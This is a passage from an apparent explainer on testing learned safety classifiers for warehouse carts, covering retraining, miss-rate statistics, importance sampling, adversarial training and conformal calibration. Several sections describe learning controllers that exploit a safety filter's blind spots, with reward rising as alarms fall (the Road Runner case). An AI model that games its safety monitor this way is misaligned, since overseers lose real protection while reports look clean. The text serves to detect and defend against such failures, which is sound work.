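As with DAgger, the controller has to make the mistakes before anyone can label them, so the carts would need a simulator or dummies. If the engineers retrain only on recent cases, the classifier may start missing older dangers, so *FAITH* keeps earlier unsafe and borderline cases in the training data.

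*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that the classifier and the controller can settle on shared errors if they keep adapting to each other without outside information. Each round would reinforce those errors, as wrong labels do, so some of the labels need to come from people or from measured outcomes.

How often to retrain is a matter of judgement. *Rollback* (2026) keeps updating its world model because the controller, as it improves, drifts towards the states that the training data cover least. *WoVR* (2026) updates its model only rarely, to keep training stable. Updating a danger classifier less often also reduces testing, since engineers have to retest each new version.

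### Limiting the search

Engineers can also make the controller optimize less strongly. If the planner compares 100 actions instead of 1,000, the risk in the example falls from 65% to 10% per decision. It could also compare all 1,000 and pick at random from the 100 best that the classifier accepts. On average, one of those 100 is dangerous, so the risk is 1% per decision. Both methods lower the task score, and the risk still adds up over many decisions.

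A learning controller is usually limited in how far each update may change its behaviour. Gao and colleagues tested the critics of two methods, one of which has such a limit, and that method's critic still gave estimates that were too low. Many small updates can add up to a large change, as seems to have happened over the 16 million frames of Road Runner. Limiting the total change from a tested controller would be stricter, but it would also rule out most of the improvement the operator wanted from learning.

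A planner with a learned model can look less far ahead to give prediction errors less time to build up. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a "safe horizon" within which the model cannot reverse the ranking of two behaviours by more than a set tolerance. However, a planner with a short horizon may not predict harms that early actions make unavoidable but that happen later.

Another option is to make the classifier more pessimistic where it is uncertain. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) trains several critics and combines their estimates of harm into a deliberately high one. This also rules out some safe behaviour, and it fails when all the critics make the same mistake.

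### Freezing the controller

A frozen controller no longer learns, so it cannot discover new misses through training or forget what it has learned. In Pong, the program made no catastrophic attempts with both learning and randomness switched off. Freezing also lets engineers test the exact combination of controller and classifier that will run in the warehouse.

But if the controller has already learned to use a miss, freezing the controller preserves that behavior. A frozen planner still compares 1,000 actions before each move, so the 65% in the example does not change. The warehouse can also change after the software is frozen.

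In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated such a change with a car that moved 1.5 times as fast as expected in a slippery area. Learned filters trained on normal ground failed to stop it from hitting an obstacle. One of them estimated uncertainty by comparing several models' predictions, but the predictions agreed until the collision because they were all wrong in the same way. Cao and Bansal's filter instead compared each prediction with what the car observed next and became more cautious when the two differed. It steered the car away in time. But it can react only after a prediction has been wrong, so it offers little protection when it is too late to act after the first error.

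### Rising reward and falling alarms

A rise in task reward is suspicious when the number of alarms falls at the same time. A controller produces this pattern when it replaces blocked actions with dangerous ones the classifier misses, because it collects the reward without raising an alarm. In Road Runner, deaths and reward rose together once the program had found its new way of dying. Earlier bursts of deaths had come with lower reward, which suggests they were ordinary mistakes.

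The same pattern also appears when nothing is wrong, because a controller that has learned to keep its distance triggers fewer alarms and wastes less time braking. Some engineers train for this deliberately. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) rewards a controller for proposing actions close to those the filter would allow, and *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots together with their filters so that they learn to avoid needless overrides. If the filter misses some dangers, though, the same training could also teach a controller to take the dangerous actions it misses.

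To tell the two apart, engineers need a measurement that does not depend on the classifier. Suppose the carts' alarms fall from 28 a day to 10 while deliveries rise by 5%. A separate laser scanner on each bumper could record the gap left when the cart stops. If the gaps have stayed the same or grown, the controller has probably learned to drive better. If they have shrunk, it may be relying on the classifier's misses, and engineers should watch the recordings in which it gained the most time. They should pause training while they check, because each further round could reward the same misses.

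## Estimating the miss rate when dangerous cases are rare

Testers can measure a classifier's miss rate only on dangerous cases. The cart fleet meets just 100 of these a year, but the operator needs evidence for a miss rate of 1 in 10,000. Testers can wait for more dangerous cases, simulate them, search for cases that fool the classifier, or try to calculate the miss rate from the classifier's internal structure.

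### The rule of three

Suppose the classifier catches all n dangerous cases in a test. If its true miss rate is m and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − m)^n. Testers commonly rule out any value of m that would make the clean result less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − m)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When m is small, ln(1 − m) is very close to −m, so

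m ≈ 3/n

After n dangerous cases without a miss, testers can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Testing 300 cases without a miss supports a miss rate below 1%, and testing 30,000 supports one below 1 in 10,000. At 100 dangerous cases a year, the carts would need 300 years to encounter 30,000.

If the classifier misses something during the test, the testers need more cases:

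| Misses in the test | Upper limit on the miss rate | Dangerous cases needed to show 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 78,000 |

The carts' classifier caught 99 of 100 dangers in its first year. The best estimate of its miss rate is 1%, but the upper limit is 4.7%. At that rate, the chance of at least one miss in a year would be over 99%, rather than 63%.

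A good classifier can easily fail this kind of test. If its true miss rate is 1 in 20,000, half the allowed rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a miss. Even at 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

The rule also assumes the test cases are a random sample of the dangers the carts will meet. If testers use 30,000 video frames of one arm behind one pallet, they have something closer to a single case. If engineers correct the classifier after a miss and repeat the test on the same cases, a result with no misses means little, because they have fitted the classifier to those cases.

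Testers must also find the dangerous cases without the classifier's help. If they review only its alarms, they will see none of the dangers it missed, and the miss rate will appear to be zero. Laser scanners on the bumpers could find the missed dangers, except those their beams can't detect.

Operators can shorten the wait by pooling their data. If 300 similar warehouses ran the same classifier, together they would encounter 30,000 dangerous cases in a year. But the pooled miss rate would be an average, and the rate at a warehouse with unusual pallets could be much higher.

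### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, made the same calculation for driverless cars. They wrote R for the chance of driving one mile without a failure and C for the level of confidence, so that

C = 1 − R^n, and therefore n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R)

In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, which is a reliability R of 99.9999989% per mile. To show with 95% confidence that a test fleet is at least this reliable, it would have to drive n = 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

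This is the best case, since it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars would have to drive to measure their death rate to within 20%. The uncertainty in a count of x deaths is about 1.96 × √x, or 1.96/√x as a share of the count. Setting that share to 0.2 gives x = 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a test with no injuries needs only a few million miles.

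They concluded that companies could not drive enough test miles before release to show how safe their cars were in terms of deaths. Waymo has since driven about the required distance with paying passengers. It reported more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. At the rate of over 4 million miles a week that it gave in an earlier update, it would have passed 275 million in July.

The test also requires that nobody die, so the distance alone does not meet it. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported that a man died in Dallas in August after another car hit him and he then hit a Waymo. The human death rate counts deaths regardless of who caused them, so a fair comparison would probably have to count this one too.

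The comparison has other weaknesses. The 275 million miles figure is based on the national death rate, but Waymo advises against using national averages because crash rates vary so much from place to place. Waymo's miles also come from many software versions, while the rule of three applies to one unchanged system, so strictly the count would restart with every update.

The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. On its safety data page, Waymo reports that over 170.7 million miles through December 2025, its cars had 92% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had on similar streets. That is 35 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 for Waymo and 38 for the human drivers. The upper limit for a count of 3 is 7.8, about a fifth of 38. So if the human figure is right, the cars had about 80% fewer of these crashes even at that upper limit. With data through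 June 2026, Waymo puts the reduction at 95%.

Crash data can't show a classifier's miss rate, however, because a crash also depends on the brakes, the fallback action and other drivers. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) covers 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, based on Waymo's own accounts. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The Waymos' own mistakes were nearly all excessive caution, such as stopping in a freeway lane. Crash data also leave out misses that end harmlessly, such as Waymo's cars driving past stopped school buses during the same period.

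### Life-critical software and prior evidence

Engineers had this problem long before driverless cars. In the early 1990s, the NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that testing could not show whether flight software was reliable enough for lives to depend on it. The usual target for such software was one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running day and night.

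Butler and Finelli also argued that running two separately written programs side by side does not avoid the testing problem. Suppose each program fails in one hour out of 100,000. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, which is better than the target. But if one failure in 1,000 is common to both programs, they fail together once in 100 million hours, which is ten times the target rate. Testers would have to show that such shared failures are extremely rare, and this takes about as much testing as showing that a single program meets the target.

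Other reliability researchers replied that engineers never start from complete ignorance. They know how a system was designed, which parts of it they have proved correct and how earlier versions performed. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this prior evidence with test results and assumes as little as possible about everything else.

For the carts, suppose the engineers' prior evidence makes them confident, with probability θ, that the miss rate is at most a = 1 in 100,000. They want to show that it is at most b = 1 in 10,000. The method makes the most pessimistic assumptions that fit their belief. If they are right, the miss rate is exactly a, the worst value they allowed. If they are wrong, it is only just above b, where a bad classifier is most likely to pass the test by luck. After n dangers without a miss, the probability that the miss rate is at most b is then at least

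θ(1 − a)^n / [θ(1 − a)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

The table shows how many clean cases bring this to 95%.

| Prior confidence θ | Dangerous cases needed | Years of fleet operation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 | 327 |
| 80% | 17,300 | 173 |
| 90% | 8,300 | 83 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

Strong prior evidence therefore greatly reduces the testing needed, while weak evidence doesn't reduce it at all. In the last row, the reduction comes entirely from the engineers' confidence. A braking formula that engineers have proved and checked on the track might justify a θ of 90%. It is hard to see what would justify such confidence in a neural network that has to tell arms from plastic film, before anyone has tested it on many arms.

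### Importance sampling

A simulator can produce 30,000 dangerous scenes in an afternoon. But if it draws them as often as they occur in reality, most will be ordinary ones that the classifier handles easily. Testers can instead use importance sampling, which means simulating the difficult scenes far more often than they occur and correcting the estimated miss rate for this afterwards.

If a scene x has real probability p(x) and the simulator draws it with probability q(x), a miss on that scene has weight p(x)/q(x). The estimated miss rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of scenes drawn.

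Suppose plastic film partly hides the obstacle in 1 of every 1,000 dangerous scenes. The testers simulate 2,000 scenes, half of them with film.

- A miss in a film scene has the weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002.
- A miss in any other scene has the weight 0.999/0.5 = 1.998.

The classifier misses 50 of the 1,000 film scenes and none of the others. The estimate is

(50 × 0.002 + 0 × 1.998)/2,000 = 0.00005

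or 1 in 20,000. If the testers had drawn 2,000 scenes at their real frequencies, they would have seen about two with film and probably no misses at all.

The estimate that puts the carts well within their target is uncertain. A single miss among the 1,000 scenes without film would have raised it to about 1 in 950. By the rule of three, finding no misses in those scenes shows only that the miss rate without film is below 0.3%, which is thirty times the target. The testers measured the miss rate well only for the danger they had thought of.

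A tester who doesn't know which scenes are difficult can let a program look for them. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on three small language models. The rare event was a model producing one particular word or word fragment immediately after random text of a certain kind. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to learn the true probabilities, and chose events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the events even once.

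The two importance-sampling methods used the model's calculations to find which changes to the text made the rare output more likely, then sampled such texts more often. They gave the best estimates of all the methods tested, but they depend on finding at least one input that triggers the event. If they find none, they estimate its probability as zero, which is the most dangerous error when the event is a catastrophe.

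### Splitting a rare event into steps

Another method, multilevel splitting, approaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe its general form. For the carts it would work like this:

1. Simulate 1,000 approaches to an obstacle and note how small the gap became in each.
2. Keep the 100 approaches with the smallest gaps and discard the rest.
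3. Copy these until there are 1,000 again, and vary each copy slightly without letting its gap grow beyond the limit just reached.
4. Repeat until the carts hit the obstacle.

In each round, the testers keep one approach in ten. If the carts start to collide after six rounds, the probability of a collision is about 0.1^6, or one in a million. The testers need thousands of simulations to estimate this, instead of millions.

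The method needs a measure of how close a run came to failure. The gap works well for late braking but less well for a blind spot, because an arm that looks exactly like film may get a low danger score without any intermediate stages to guide the early rounds.

Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to the internal signals of the same three language models. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the strongest alternative on two models and nearly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the alternative could do better because it tended to overestimate. A warehouse operator should probably accept overestimates, since they lead to extra testing, while an underestimate could lead to a death.

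All these methods measure the miss rate in the simulator. If simulated film is slightly more transparent than real film, the classifier may detect every simulated arm but miss real ones, and more simulation will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. Testers can check by restaging some scenes with real pallets and dummies, but 300 staged scenes without a miss only support a real miss rate below 1% for scenes of that kind. They would again need 30,000 scenes without a miss to confirm a rate below 1 in 10,000 by staging alone.

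### Searching for every catastrophe in advance

Testers use importance sampling to find failures and count them, but they can also search for failures in order to remove them. In 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a procedure that would in principle find every catastrophe before a machine is deployed.

In this framework, the machine acts in episodes, and each episode leaves a record of what it observed and did. An "oracle", such as a safety engineer, reads the record and decides whether it is catastrophic. The oracle cannot help during real operation, because a cart has to brake before anybody could review its decision. But it can judge invented records as well as real ones, so testers can ask it about dangers that have never occurred. It should call a record catastrophic only if the machine made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible.

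Before each real episode, the testers "harden" the machine:

1. They run it in every possible environment.
2. If the oracle finds a catastrophic record, they add it to the training data with a penalty, retrain the machine and return to step 1.
3. If it finds none, the real episode begins.

The loop ends if the machine can learn from its mistakes. Each catastrophe found is a new training example, so the number of rounds is limited by the number of examples the machine needs to learn to avoid catastrophes, plus the number of episodes. When the loop ends, without anyone having been hurt, the machine no longer fails in any environment the testers considered.

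Step 1 is the obstacle. Suppose one of ten things can happen in the warehouse at each moment, such as a person stepping out or a box falling. Over 20 moments, there are 10^20 possible sequences. Running them all at a million simulations per second would take about 3 million years. In a real warehouse, far more than ten things can happen at each moment.

The framework also assumes that some way of behaving avoids catastrophe in every environment. If a shelf can fall on a worker whatever the cart does, no cart will pass. Either the oracle must judge the cart's decisions as well as the outcome, or the testers must leave such environments out. The oracle must also be able to recognise a catastrophe, which gets harder as machines take actions that people don't fully understand.

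Christiano's practical version replaces the exhaustive search with an adversary, a second program that acts as the environment. The adversary gets a reward of +1 when it causes a catastrophe and −1 when it doesn't, so it learns where the machine is weak. The machine trains on each catastrophe the adversary finds. The real episode begins once the adversary has failed to cause a catastrophe in N games in a row. In Road Runner, a learning controller accidentally did something similar, but it found the classifier's misses during the run that was supposed to have none.

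If a skilled adversary causes no catastrophe in N = 300 games, then by the rule of three we can be about 95% confident that this adversary, playing in this way, wins less than 1% of the time. This is weaker than the hoped-for conclusion that the real world won't cause a catastrophe either, because a better adversary might win every game, and a real warehouse might contain something this adversary never learned to produce.

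### Redwood Research's search with people

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tested adversarial training on a task suggested by Christiano (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and a classifier had to block any new sentence in which a character was injured. An injury that the classifier missed represented a catastrophe.

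They first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts. Then they attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each:

- Hired contractors wrote stories with injuries that the classifier labelled safe.
- A language model rephrased these stories, and the team kept the versions that still fooled the classifier.
- Contractors rewrote stories with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

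The team then measured how long contractors needed, on average, to find a new failure. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| How contractors searched | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |

The training clearly made failures harder to find, and those that remained seemed somewhat less serious. Before the training, the classifier let through a scene in which a character is told to look at their hand because it is "your only one". The worst example in a small sample from the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died earlier. Earlier versions also missed most of the examples that the final classifier missed, so the retraining probably created few new failures.

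Still, a contractor could break the final classifier in less than half an hour. The contractors also mostly found borderline cases, while the researchers, who searched in other ways, found stories with direct injuries. If the team had relied on the contractors alone, it would have overestimated the classifier.

The miss rate on ordinary stories did not measurably change. Every version of the classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 injurious excerpts in a random test set. Two misses put the upper limit on the miss rate at about 1 in 390, and three put it at about 1 in 320, so the test could not have detected a moderate improvement. Finding those 2,447 required labelling 100,033 excerpts at least twice each. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" because the team had hoped for far higher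 reliability.

Engineers can't calculate a miss rate from how long a search takes to find a miss. One classifier might miss only one danger in a billion, but the highlighting tool might find that kind of miss in five minutes. Another might miss one danger in 100 because of an unusual pallet that no contractor thinks of. The second would look better in this test but be far more dangerous in the warehouse. A search is most useful when it finds a miss, because even one proves that the classifier can fail and shows the engineers what to fix.

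### Estimating tail risk from a model's internals

All the methods so far require running the classifier on dangerous cases and observing a failure. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), from the AI safety nonprofit Alignment Research Center, proposes calculating the probability of failure from a network's internal structure, without finding an input that makes it fail. "Tail risk" means the risk of very rare events.

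Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of why this could work. Suppose an analysis of a system shows that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^−18. Random testing would take about 10^18 runs to find one case, but about 3 million runs are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately.

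Real networks are rarely that simple, so the 2024 proposal works through them layer by layer. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In the simplest version, the analyst describes the inputs with a multidimensional bell curve, which specifies the average of each number and how the numbers vary together. The analyst then calculates the bell curve that best fits each layer's output in turn, and uses the last curve to calculate the probability of failure.

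The method can fail because the curves leave out information. The center describes a network that calculates a complicated yes-or-no value in one layer, calculates it again in the next and checks whether the two agree. They always do, but the curves don't record that both values came from the same calculation, so the method treats them as two coin tosses and puts the chance of agreement at 50%. The center calls this layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed and offers it as a starting point.

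For the carts, plastic film could weaken the classifier's internal signals for shape, colour and movement at once. An analysis that treated the three signals as independent would then greatly underestimate the miss rate.

The method also needs a precise definition of failure. An analyst can learn from the classifier's internals when it will output "safe", but not whether somebody is standing behind the film. The center assumes a "catastrophe detector" for this purpose and concedes that a detector may miss some catastrophes completely. The carts' testers could use a simulator that tracks where every person is, though the same doubts about realism would apply. The estimate also applies only to the mix of inputs the analyst chose, so it can be wrong when the warehouse changes.

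The results since then are mixed. Wu and Hilton tested a method of this type that splits each set of internal signals into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a use for such methods where searching is hopeless. For example, if a model scrambles its input with a secure code, nobody can find an input that gives a particular output, but we can easily estimate how often that output occurs by treating the result as random.

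The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, published in May 2026, reports a clearer success. The center's method beat random sampling on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the calculations. It did especially well on rare events. Random sampling with N runs is almost useless for probabilities well below 1/N, but the new method sometimes came within 30% of the right answer at probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N.

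But those networks were untrained, with random parameters. Training creates the kind of hidden connections that the method ignores. The Alignment Research Center says in *AlgZoo* that even matching random sampling on a trained network with 432 parameters would be a "major research breakthrough". A classifier that reads camera images has millions of parameters, so the carts' testers can't use this approach yet.

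### Known and unknown kinds of danger

Testers can get the most out of these methods by estimating two quantities separately. The first is the miss rate on the kinds of danger they know about, k. The second is the share of real dangers that belong to kinds they have not thought of, u. In the worst case, the classifier misses every danger of an unknown kind, so its overall miss rate is at most

k + u

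Testers can lower the upper limit on k fairly quickly by staging dangers with dummies and real pallets. At 82 a day, they would stage about 30,000 in a year. If the classifier catches them all, and the staged scenes are a fair sample of the known kinds of danger, the upper limit on k falls to about 1 in 10,000.

The testers can't estimate u from staged scenes, because nobody can stage a danger they haven't thought of, so they need real dangers from ordinary operation. Suppose the fleet meets 300 over three years, and every one belongs to a kind on the testers' list. By the rule of three, u is below 1%. The overall limit on the miss rate is then about 1%, and another million staged scenes would hardly change it. To bring u below 1 in 10,000, the testers would again need 300 years of operation.

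They can improve on the worst-case estimate by testing how well the classifier detects unfamiliar dangers. They could train a copy without film scenes and test it on film, then do the same for each of the other kinds on their list. If these copies catch 90% of the dangers left out of their training, and truly unknown dangers are about as hard to detect, the overall miss rate is at most about 0.1%. With 100 dangers a year, the chance of a miss each year could still be 10%, ten times the 1% the operator was willing to accept.

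## Choosing a threshold and a safety margin

Engineers can reduce a classifier's miss rate without retraining it by lowering the threshold, so that the carts also brake for cases that score as only slightly dangerous. Each reduction in the threshold adds false alarms, and eventually the carts barely drive, so engineers need a way to decide how low to set it.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a proposed action is dangerous. Blocking the action costs C_alarm, the cost of a false alarm, if the action was in fact safe. Allowing it costs C_miss, the cost of a miss, if it was dangerous. Blocking is therefore cheaper on average when (1 − p) × C_alarm is less than p × C_miss, or

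p > C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss)

Elkan (2001) derived this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and noted that it can justify acting on something that is probably false. For example, a bank may refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

If a catastrophe is as bad as a million false alarms, and every miss causes one, the cart should brake whenever p exceeds about one in a million. If only one miss in ten ends in catastrophe, the average miss is as bad as 100,000 false alarms, and the threshold rises to about one in 100,000.

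One in a million is a demanding threshold for these carts. On average, one in 100,000 of their decisions is dangerous, so a classifier that could not tell decisions apart would give every decision a p of 1 in 100,000, and the carts would never move. A cart may drive only if the classifier gives the decision a p of at most a tenth of this average. The classifier that catches 99 of the 100 yearly dangers meets the threshold for decisions it labels safe, because only one of those roughly 10 million decisions is dangerous.

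Elkan also warns that all the costs must be measured from the same baseline. A well-known data set on German bank loans came with a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same after either refusal. Engineers would make the same mistake if they counted the time a cart loses by stopping for a false alarm but not for a real one. This hardly changes the threshold when a miss is a million times as bad as a stop. But if a miss only dents a box, and is ten times as bad as a stop, the mistake lowers the threshold from the correct 10% to 9%.

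The operator is unwilling to accept even one catastrophe, but making C_miss infinite would set the threshold to zero. The carts would then block every action, because no classifier trained on a finite amount of data can justify a probability of exactly zero. An operator who does not want to put a price on a death can set a risk budget instead. For the carts, a yearly risk of 1% requires a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 if every miss is a catastrophe, and the engineers then look for the threshold that achieves it.

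### Scores and probabilities

The cost rule needs a true probability, but a classifier's score is rarely a true probability at such low values. One reason is that the share of dangerous cases can differ between the training data and the warehouse. Suppose half of the training examples were dangerous, while only one in 100,000 decisions in the warehouse is. Elkan proved how to correct a score for this if nothing else differs. Here, the engineers divide the odds by 100,000, so a score of 9%, which means odds of about 1 to 10, becomes odds of about 1 to a million. The right threshold for the raw score is therefore about 9%, and engineers who set it to one in a million would stop the carts almost all the time.

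The corrected score can still be wrong. Elkan describes how naive Bayes, a simple type of classifier, usually ranks cases in the right order but tends to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. To confirm that a score means a one-in-a-million chance of danger, testers would need about 3 million decisions with that score and no danger among them. People who label images make mistakes far more often than once in a million, so their labels could not confirm it.

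*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) describes a method that doesn't require estimating probabilities. Engineers remove safe examples from the training data so that a classifier with an ordinary threshold of 50% makes the decisions they want. They keep a fraction C_alarm/C_miss of the safe examples. If C_miss is a million times C_alarm, 10 million safe examples would shrink to ten, far too few to learn from.

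A more useful method here, also from the survey, tries thresholds on labelled examples and keeps the best one, so the classifier only has to rank cases correctly. Conformal calibration also relies only on ranking, and it provides a guarantee.

### Margins in metres

When the classifier's error is in distance, engineers can allow for it with a margin, which is extra distance between the cart and the estimated danger boundary. For example, a cart moving at 4 m/s needs 2.8 m to stop. If the learned boundary can be wrong by up to 0.5 m, the cart should start braking at 3.3 m.

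The engineers have to justify the 0.5 m. They might build it up from separate measurements:

- The camera overestimates the gap by at most 0.2 m, according to a comparison with a laser scanner.
- The brakes bite after at most 0.25 seconds instead of 0.2, which adds 0.2 m.
- The speed reading is at most 2% too low, which adds about 0.1 m.

All three errors would have to reach their limits at once to use up the whole margin. That will seldom happen, so adding the limits is cautious as long as each one is right. But if a wet floor reduces the braking from 4 to 3 m/s², the cart needs 3.5 m even without any of these errors, and the margin is too small. The margin should also vary with speed, because at 2 m/s the same three errors add up to only 0.33 m.

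Engineers can also derive a limit from the model. Suppose they can show that its estimate of braking distance changes by at most 5 m per 1 m/s change in speed. If they test the model at speeds 0.1 m/s apart, every speed in between is within 0.05 m/s of a tested one, so the estimate there is within 0.25 m of the estimate at the nearest tested speed.

A margin of this kind does not protect an arm that the classifier mistakes for plastic film, because the cart then detects no obstacle to keep its distance from. To reduce such misses, engineers have to move the threshold on the classifier's score.

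### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets this threshold from examples of danger. It works with any classifier that gives each case a safety score, where higher means safer:

1. Collect n dangerous cases that played no part in training the classifier.
2. Calculate the safety score of each.
3. Choose α, the highest acceptable probability of missing a new danger.
4. Calculate k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋, which means α(n + 1) rounded down.
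5. Find the k-th highest of the n scores, and from then on accept an action only if it scores above that.

With n = 999 and α = 1%, k is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score. If a new dangerous case is of the same kind as the 999 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when they are all ranked by score. It gets past the filter only if it lands in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/1,000, or 1%. This limit on misses holds even if the scores are inaccurate, but poor scores lead to a high threshold and many false alarms.

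The smallest α that n cases can support is 1/(n + 1). Below that, k is zero and the filter has to block everything. Guaranteeing an α of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires at least 9,999 dangerous cases, which take 100 years of cart operation to collect. With exactly 9,999 cases, the threshold is the highest score among them.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to driver warnings and robot grasping in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. For the driver warnings, a model predicted where other road users would move. The safety score was the predicted distance to the nearest one, with those in the car's direction of travel counted as closer. They found that about 30 dangerous cases are enough for a useful system with a 5% miss rate, and the false alarm rate stayed below 1% in many set-ups.

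They also proved that no method that relies only on the ranking of scores can do much better with so few cases. If such a method guarantees a miss rate of at most ε from T dangerous cases, its false alarm rate is at least 1 − (1 + T)ε. If the cart engineers tried to guarantee a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 from one year's 100 dangerous cases, the carts would have to stop for at least 99% of safe decisions.

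A classifier with a low average miss rate can still have a much higher miss rate for dangers that involve people, as the maze filter did for the block. Engineers can calibrate separately for each kind of danger and apply the strictest of the resulting thresholds to everything. To limit the miss rate for dangers that involve people to 1%, they then need at least 99 such cases for calibration.

### Average guarantees and particular thresholds

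Conformal calibration needs only about a third of the 30,000 cases that the rule of three requires for a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, because its guarantee is weaker. The 1% in the example is an average over all the sets of 999 cases that the engineers might have collected. For the set they did collect, there is about a 46% chance that the true miss rate exceeds 1%.

*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) showed this in a small simulated example. The calibrated predictors met a 5% target on average, but many individual ones did not. Engineers who want to be 95% confident that their own threshold meets its target can make it stricter. With 999 cases, they would use the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth-highest. For a target of 1 in 10,000, they would again need about 30,000 cases.

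The average miss rate is still useful for a yearly forecast. If each of the 100 dangers in a year has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through, averaged over possible calibration samples, the chance of any miss that year is at most 1%. But a threshold set from an unlucky sample keeps its higher miss rate until someone replaces it, so one fleet can have several misses while another has none.

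Farid and colleagues used a different method, PAC-Bayes, which gives an upper limit on error that holds with high confidence for the specific predictor the engineers trained. The limit is the error on the training examples plus a penalty, which grows with how far training moved the predictor from its starting point and shrinks with more examples. They also set separate limits for misses and false alarms, because otherwise training can favor a predictor that never raises an alarm. In one of their examples, where 12.5% of cases were failures, such a predictor had the lowest possible total error.

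Researchers trained a network to predict from depth images whether a drone was about to crash, so that the drone could land first. The drone needed half a second to stop, so the warning had to come at least ten images before the crash. They trained the network on 10,000 simulated obstacle courses and used another 10,000 to refine it and calculate the warning threshold.

| Result for the drone | Ordinary obstacles | Obstacles hidden behind others |
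|---|---|---|
| Flights that crash without the predictor | 25.3% | 51.4% |
| Guaranteed limit on wrong predictions | 12.8% | 15.4% |
| Wrong predictions in simulation | 10.1% | 12.5% |
| Wrong predictions in 15 real flights | 1 | 2 |

All three errors in the 30 real flights were false alarms. But only 11 of the flights would have crashed, so catching all 11 shows only that the miss rate was below about 24%. The guaranteed limits were close to the actual error rates, which is impressive for a neural network, but far above 1 in 10,000. Even if the part of the penalty that depends on training were zero, this method would need about 700 million obstacle courses to bring the rest down to that level.

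### Larger margins only where they help

Engineers can also use calibration to choose the size of the margin. MS, Dsouza and Prakash (2025) did this for barrier functions in *CPED-NCBFs*. A barrier function is positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones, and the controller must always have an action that keeps the value from falling below zero. The researchers trained a network as a barrier function, measured how badly it violated these conditions on states not used in training, and retrained it with a margin large enough to cover nearly all the violations.

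They compared this with a fixed margin on a simulated vehicle that had to drive round an obstacle:

| Training examples | Unsafe runs with a fixed margin | Unsafe runs with a calibrated margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| 5,000 | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

The calibrated margin helped most when data was scarce, because a large margin made the vehicle very cautious. With 10,000 examples, the difference was too small to mean much in a test of 100 runs. The guarantee applies to a share of states rather than of trips, so if 1% of states break the conditions, a cart that passes through hundreds of states per trip could meet one on most trips. Only a proof that covers the whole region rules this out.

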